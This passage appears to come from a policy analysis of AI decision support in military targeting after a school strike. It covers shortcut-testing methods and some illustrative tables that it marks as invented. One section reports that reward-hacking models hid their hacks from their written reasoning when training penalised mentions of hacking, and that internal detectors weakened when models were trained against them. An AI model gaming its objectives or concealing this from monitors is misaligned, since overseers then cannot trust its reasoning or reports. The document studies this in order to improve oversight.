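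Officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. That is plausible, since a map of civilian sites around the Minab base should have included a school that had been open for years. But no one has compared similar campaigns with and without the programme. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* also reports that David Deptula, a retired air force general, doubts that the approach would suit a war against an equally powerful enemy. His objection is reasonable for moving targets under fire, but much weaker for a building that planners listed years before the war.

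The cuts have not changed the legal duty to verify. The Pentagon has removed most of the staff from its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but it cannot close the institution without Congress, which established it by law. The 2023 presumption of civilian status is less secure because it is in the Law of War Manual, the department's own guidance, which a defence secretary can have rewritten.

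According to Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, the US also has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Any government would find it hard to accept an automatic halt to a whole campaign, and an enemy might try to provoke one. A narrower rule could suspend strikes only on targets that share the suspected fault. After Minab, for example, it could have covered every building that stood beside a base and had an old label, until somebody had looked at a new picture of it.

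Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Whether this helps depends on what the software compares. A program that checks each entry against a new satellite picture and a public map could find the playground at the annex, but a language model that only rereads the entry would find no conflict, because the name and the code are both military.

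The Pentagon's published casualty figures cannot show whether such checks work. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon acknowledged its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excludes deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. The total does not separate people whom forces misidentified from people who died near a correctly identified target.

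### What Palantir has offered

Palantir also promotes its software as a way to protect civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported this emphasis in November and linked it to the challenge the company expects in a divided Washington. Palantir has a large commercial stake in the claim. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status that Hudson says is meant to secure its funding.

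Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave an interview to CBS in October. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's model has "already been replaced" and reports his claim that the change had no operational impact. That may be true of the pace of work, but it is not evidence that the new model makes no more mistakes than the old one. Two models could produce equally fluent summaries of the annex's record while only one includes the fact that the label is eight years old.

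A check on the age of data would have mattered more at Minab than any other feature, but accounts of it conflict. Bo writes that platforms of this kind can already flag old data and prompt users to verify it, and that failing to set them up properly would breach the duty to take precautions. Bloomberg's sources said some staff had expected Maven to flag old data, but it did not. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the school as a target. The feature may have been missing, switched off or limited to another part of the system.

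Palantir lets armed forces decide how to use its products, according to MyJoyOnline. This arrangement is normal between a supplier and a customer, but it limits what the company can promise, because a customer may switch off a check or ignore its warnings. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that armed forces are deploying these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A commander with that aim has a reason to turn off any check that shortens the list.

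No one has published an independent measurement of Palantir's new checks. The nearest evidence is Shabibi's analysis of Somalia, which found no sign that Maven had reduced harm. That analysis covers a much older version of the software, so it cannot show that the new checks fail.

Outside testers could try the checks on records whose true status they know. Suppose they use 1,000 records, 50 of which contain errors, such as outdated entries for a converted school or a relocated embassy. A check that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct records would produce 40 useful warnings and about 48 false ones. Investigating all 88 at 20 minutes each would take about 29 hours, which is feasible for a planned campaign. But the check would miss ten errors, and staff might examine those records less carefully because they were not flagged. So the testers should also measure how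 many errors people catch on their own, with the check on and with it off.

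## Checks on models

Even when the target record is accurate, a model can misclassify a site by giving too much weight to a surface cue such as the site's name. Testers can detect this by changing the cue. Developers can correct it in several ways, but most work only if someone already knows the cue.

### Changing only the place name

Suppose a language model classifies sites as military or civilian using files that each contain a description, a summary of satellite images, some intelligence reports and a database code. Testers take the files of 200 sites they have visited, half of them military, and make two versions of each file, one with a neutral name, such as Orchard Annex, and one with a military name, such as Garrison Annex. They replace the name wherever it occurs and change nothing else. Any results given for this test are invented.

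| Class with neutral name | Class with military name | Civilian sites | Military sites | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Civilian | 68 | 4 | 72 |
| Civilian | Military | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Military | Civilian | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Military | Military | 11 | 89 | 100 |

The model's classification changes in 28 of the 200 pairs, or 14%. In 26 of those 28, the model classifies the site as military only when it has the military name. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a million. Testers should also swap one neutral name for another, since models change some answers after any rewording.

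Overall accuracy understates the problem. With military names instead of neutral ones, it falls only from 89% to 82%, but the number of civilian sites classed as military rises from 12 to 31.

A stable answer can still be wrong. The model classes 11 civilian sites as military under both names. Suppose nine of them are schools whose files still contain an old military code. Both versions of each file include the false code, so changing the name cannot expose it. The Minab school might well have passed this test, because its label was wrong. Changing the code would not show which codes are false either, so somebody has to compare the files with the sites.

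### Why the worst group matters more than the average

In a subgroup test, testers sort the sites by both true use and the cue, then measure accuracy in each group. These figures, also invented, are for 1,000 sites with their real names.

| Group | Sites | Classed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Military site, military name | 450 | 98% |
| Civilian site, neutral name | 450 | 98% |
| Military site, neutral name | 50 | 60% |
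| Civilian site, military name | 50 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 93% |

The model's average accuracy is high because 900 of the sites have names that match their use. If a war moved schools and clinics into old barracks until all four combinations of name and use were equally common, the model would be right only 74% of the time. The average also hides a much higher risk to civilian sites with military names. The model wrongly classes 30 of these 50 sites as military, compared with only 9 of the 450 civilian sites with neutral names.

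Real models show gaps of this size. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained the language model BERT to detect toxic online comments. Its accuracy was 92.6% on average, but only 59.0% in the worst of 16 groups. Each group combined one of two labels, toxic or non-toxic, with one of eight identities that the comments mentioned, such as a religion or a sex.

Small groups give imprecise results. With 50 sites, a measured accuracy of 40% could mean a true rate from about 28% to 54%. Testers should also report missed military sites separately from civilian sites mistaken for military ones, because the worst group might consist of military sites that the model misses, and missing a barracks is a very different mistake from bombing a school.

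### Changing the training data

The most direct fix is to train the model on data in which the cue no longer predicts the answer. In the earlier example of 200 reports about buildings, the word "barracks" appeared in 95 of the 100 military reports and 5 of the 100 civilian ones. A developer could balance the data by keeping five reports of each kind (military and civilian, with and without the word), but that would discard 180 reports. With counterfactual training data, the developer keeps every report and adds a copy with the word inserted or removed and the correct label unchanged. This makes 400 reports in which the word is equally common in both classes. Either way, the developer needs correct labels and has to know that "barracks" is the cue.

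Another option is to keep the data but train for the group on which the model does worst, by making errors on the ten exceptions count more than errors on the other 190 reports. This requires a group label for every example. A method called Just Train Twice needs fewer labels, because it gives extra weight to whatever a first model got wrong. Ravuru and Srivastava could not use it on the toxic comments, because the first model made too few errors for the extra weight to work. When they used it to train BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT's accuracy on one ordinary test fell from 80% to 75%.

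Retraining only a model's last layer on balanced groups worked best for toxic comments but did not help with sentence pairs, where a different method did best. A developer therefore can't choose a repair for a targeting model based on how well the repair worked on another task.

### Finding the cues automatically

The program UNMASK looks for cues nobody has listed. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false of a given text. One pattern might be that the second sentence contains "never". UNMASK then uses statistical tests to keep the patterns that are associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.

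A pattern can be common in the data without affecting the trained classifier, so UNMASK also runs a counterfactual test. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct answer, and a different model checks the rewrites. If the classifier then assigns a clearly lower probability to the label associated with the pattern, UNMASK counts the pattern as one the classifier uses.

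UNMASK found ten patterns in a standard set of sentence pairs, including the word overlap and negation that earlier researchers had found by hand. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more training, used six. One pattern raised the odds of a particular label tenfold in the data, but neither model used it. On film reviews, UNMASK had enough examples to test 13 patterns and confirmed none. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words of praise or complaint are part of what makes a review positive or negative.

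Using the confirmed patterns to define groups raised BERT's accuracy on the HANS test of word overlap from about 52% to 65%, where guessing gives 50%. In toxic comment classification, accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. That is a good trade, but the model still got more than a quarter of the worst group wrong.

Suppressing a cue can also cause misses. When one repair method used patterns from UNMASK instead of those from a simpler search, BERT was more accurate on harmless comments that mentioned an identity but less accurate on toxic ones. A targeting model trained to ignore military names might likewise flag fewer schools but miss more barracks.

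UNMASK can find only cues that fit into a line of code, such as a word in a place name, so it would miss a general style of writing. The rewriting also changed the correct answer in 6 of the 100 examples that Ravuru and Srivastava checked. BERT and RoBERTa are small and several years old, so nobody knows how many cues the program would find in a current model.

### When every example supports the cue

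Giving exceptions more weight does nothing if the training data contains none. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by changing what happens inside the model. The paper comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

A model turns each input into a long list of numbers before it answers. Fel and colleagues subtract the average list for examples without the cue from the average for examples with it, which gives a direction that represents the cue. During training, they penalise the model if moving the numbers in that direction would change its answer. The model can still register the cue but should no longer base its answer on it.

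They tested this on 2,066 pictures of birds in which every land bird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. Accuracy in the worst group was 51.6% after normal training and between 93% and 97.7% with different versions of the penalty. They needed only 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, to find the direction.

Results were weaker in a test on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. In the training data, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. A normally trained model scored 33.3% in the worst group, compared with 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. An AI agent picked out likely misleading features without using drain labels, and models penalised for relying on those features matched or beat the balanced model in several cases. But 56% is little better than guessing, so removing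 a shortcut does not guarantee that a model learns the intended task. The test was also small, with only 25 patients in each group.

The penalty can also fail if it always acts on the same direction. In the bird experiment, training with a fixed direction moved the information about the background to another direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recomputing the direction every 50 training steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. An older method, which tries to erase the cue, left the background almost undetectable to a simple detector, but a more complex detector still found it almost perfectly. A developer who ran only the simple detector could wrongly conclude that the cue was gone.

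Fel and colleagues also studied a language model that had become more likely to give up a correct answer when a user objected. Another model flagged signs of this behaviour in fewer than 1% of the training examples, and removing 30,000 suspicious examples made little difference. With the penalty, the model gained nearly all the intended benefits of the training without becoming more agreeable.

For a targeting model, the paired examples could be pictures of the same building with and without a base beside it. But the method requires access to the model's weights, which customers of commercial developers usually do not have.

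### Hiding the name or averaging over it

An armed force that cannot retrain a model can still change the model's input. The simplest change is to withhold the site's name at first. The model classifies the site from a file without the name, and the system stores the answer before anyone adds the name. This requires knowing every place in the file where the name occurs. It fails if the rest of the file reveals the name, for instance through an address on Garrison Road, or if somebody chose the database code because of the name, as in the Cedar Star case. Matching the file to the right place still requires the name, so that has to be a separate step.

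*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) compares removing a cue with averaging over it. In averaging, the model judges one version of the text for every possible value of the cue, and the answers are then combined.

Suppose 95% of the military sites in the training data had military names, compared with 5% of the civilian ones. A model that had learned this would multiply the odds that a site is military by 19 if the site had a military name and divide them by 19 if it had a neutral one. If the other evidence made a site 80% likely to be military (odds of 4 to 1), the model would give it a probability of 98.7% with a military name and 17.4% with a neutral one. Averaging these two probabilities gives 58%, whichever name the site really has.

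Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this kind of average ranks all sites in the correct order. But the average for this site is below the correct probability of 80%, and if the force investigates only sites above 75%, it will overlook this one. A weighted average can correct the error. Military names are more common among sites with evidence like this, so the military name gets a weight of 77% and the neutral one 23%, which brings the result to 80%. The weights can come from the model's own estimate of how likely each version of the text is, if that estimate is accurate. Matton and colleagues therefore run three checks and use the simple average if any check fails.

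The researchers tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the models judged whether a maths solution was correct, and the cue was the user's stated opinion. In the other, they judged from a biography whether someone was an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue was the person's gender. The researchers fine-tuned the models on data in which the cue strongly predicted the answer, then tested them on data in which that relationship was reversed. Each score below is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

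| | Maths, fine-tuned | Occupation, fine-tuned | Maths, not fine-tuned | Occupation, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Cue removed | 0.659 | 0.919 | 0.619 | 0.785 |
| Averaging, with checks | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.609 | 0.792 |
| Trained on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | not tested | not tested |

Without a repair, the fine-tuned models ranked most maths solutions backwards because they followed the user's opinion. Removing the cue is simpler than averaging and worked nearly as well, but for fine-tuned models on maths, it left the probabilities about twice as far from the true rates as averaging did.

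Both methods require the user to know the cue, and averaging also requires knowing its possible values. Gender has only a few values, but place names have thousands, so a tester would have to choose a sample of them. An edit that changes "Garrison" but leaves a mention of "the old parade ground" would remove only part of the cue.

### Citing evidence and declining to answer

A force can also require a model to cite a source for each statement. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), which includes a pilot study with Brazilian Air Force image analysts, lists traceability to sources among the requirements for such tools. A reviewer can use the citations to check the model's statements, as long as the sources have dates and the reviewer can open them.

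An accurate citation can still support a false conclusion, as it would have if a model had cited the official database entry for the Minab school. A citation also does not prove that the model's answer depended on the source. Testers can check this by deleting the cited passage. If the answer stays the same without the passage but changes when the name is changed, the name mattered more than the cited evidence.

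Another safeguard is to have the model leave a site unclassified when the evidence conflicts. Someone must define a conflict in advance, because a rule that counts every small disagreement would send most sites to analysts. One workable rule is to run the name test on every site and leave the site unclassified if the class changes. In the table of 200 pairs, this would send 28 sites to analysts, who would need about nine hours at 20 minutes per site. Of the other 172 answers, 15 would still be wrong, including those for the nine schools with old military codes, which the model classifies the same way in both versions.

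Having the model abstain when it reports low confidence is less promising, because the models that Yuan and colleagues tested were overconfident, especially on shortcut questions. An abstention should block the strike until somebody resolves it, as should a disagreement between an analyst and the software.

### Whether a model's reasoning is an adequate check

A model's written reasoning can omit the deciding cue, so reading it may not reveal which cues the model uses, although it seems easier than other checks. Google reported in October 2026 that training can make such omissions more common. Google's example concerns a different kind of shortcut from relying on a surface cue. In this kind, also called reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

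Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

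If the signs of hacking are a fair count of the hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks that a reader could find in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while silent ones would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a similar run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and not part of any released model.

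A targeting model could develop the same fault if developers penalised it for citing a site's name as evidence, because it might stop mentioning the name but keep using it. Reading the model's reasoning is still worthwhile, since a reviewer can act on a statement that the name decided the answer. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence. A counterfactual test is a better check because it measures the answer directly.

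Internal detectors have a similar weakness. When Fel and colleagues trained a language model against a detector of excessive agreement, the detector's score fell from 0.981 to 0.931 on the scale used in the table above. A newly trained detector still worked perfectly, however. Developers should therefore keep at least one check out of training.

### Testing models for wartime use

Public military benchmarks mostly measure abilities other than identifying sites. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) asks models about military rules. The best ones score above 93% in most categories but do worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. A model may know that schools are protected and still fail to recognise one. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on military decision-making and found that closed models outperformed open ones. That result could help a buyer choose a model, but it does not show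 which cues the model uses to identify a site.

Classified data may also contain cues that no public test includes, such as the format of a particular agency's reports, and war changes how well those cues work. A secret test is not necessarily better, because testers may take the correct answers from the official database. A model that repeats an outdated label from that database, such as the one on the Minab school, will then be marked correct.

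In Opinio Juris, Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey point out that the leading AI companies set most of their own safety standards. The tests used to decide whether a model is safe to sell do not cover the law of war or military decision support. Bills such as Illinois's SB315 require companies to evaluate catastrophic risks, but such rules have usually left out targeting software.

Shoker and Dorsey propose testing the whole system before deployment, including its data, its screens, its users and the pace at which they work. Independent auditors would examine the software and how people use it. States would have to prove beforehand that a system can operate within the law, rather than leaving the public to prove harm afterwards. This is reasonable because only the state has the records needed for either proof.

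A test for surface-feature shortcuts could use a sealed set of sites that someone has visited to confirm their current use, including many schools and clinics in former military buildings. Evaluators with security clearance who work for neither the command nor the supplier would run it on the classified network. If a model made no errors on 300 such schools and clinics, they could be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar sites was below 1%. They would need to repeat the test whenever the model changed, as it did when the Pentagon replaced Claude in 2026.

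Governments may object that publishing error rates would help an enemy. The objection is fair when applied to how often a model misses military sites, because an enemy who learned that the model overlooked barracks with neutral names could rename its barracks. It is much weaker when applied to how often the model mistakes schools and hospitals for targets.
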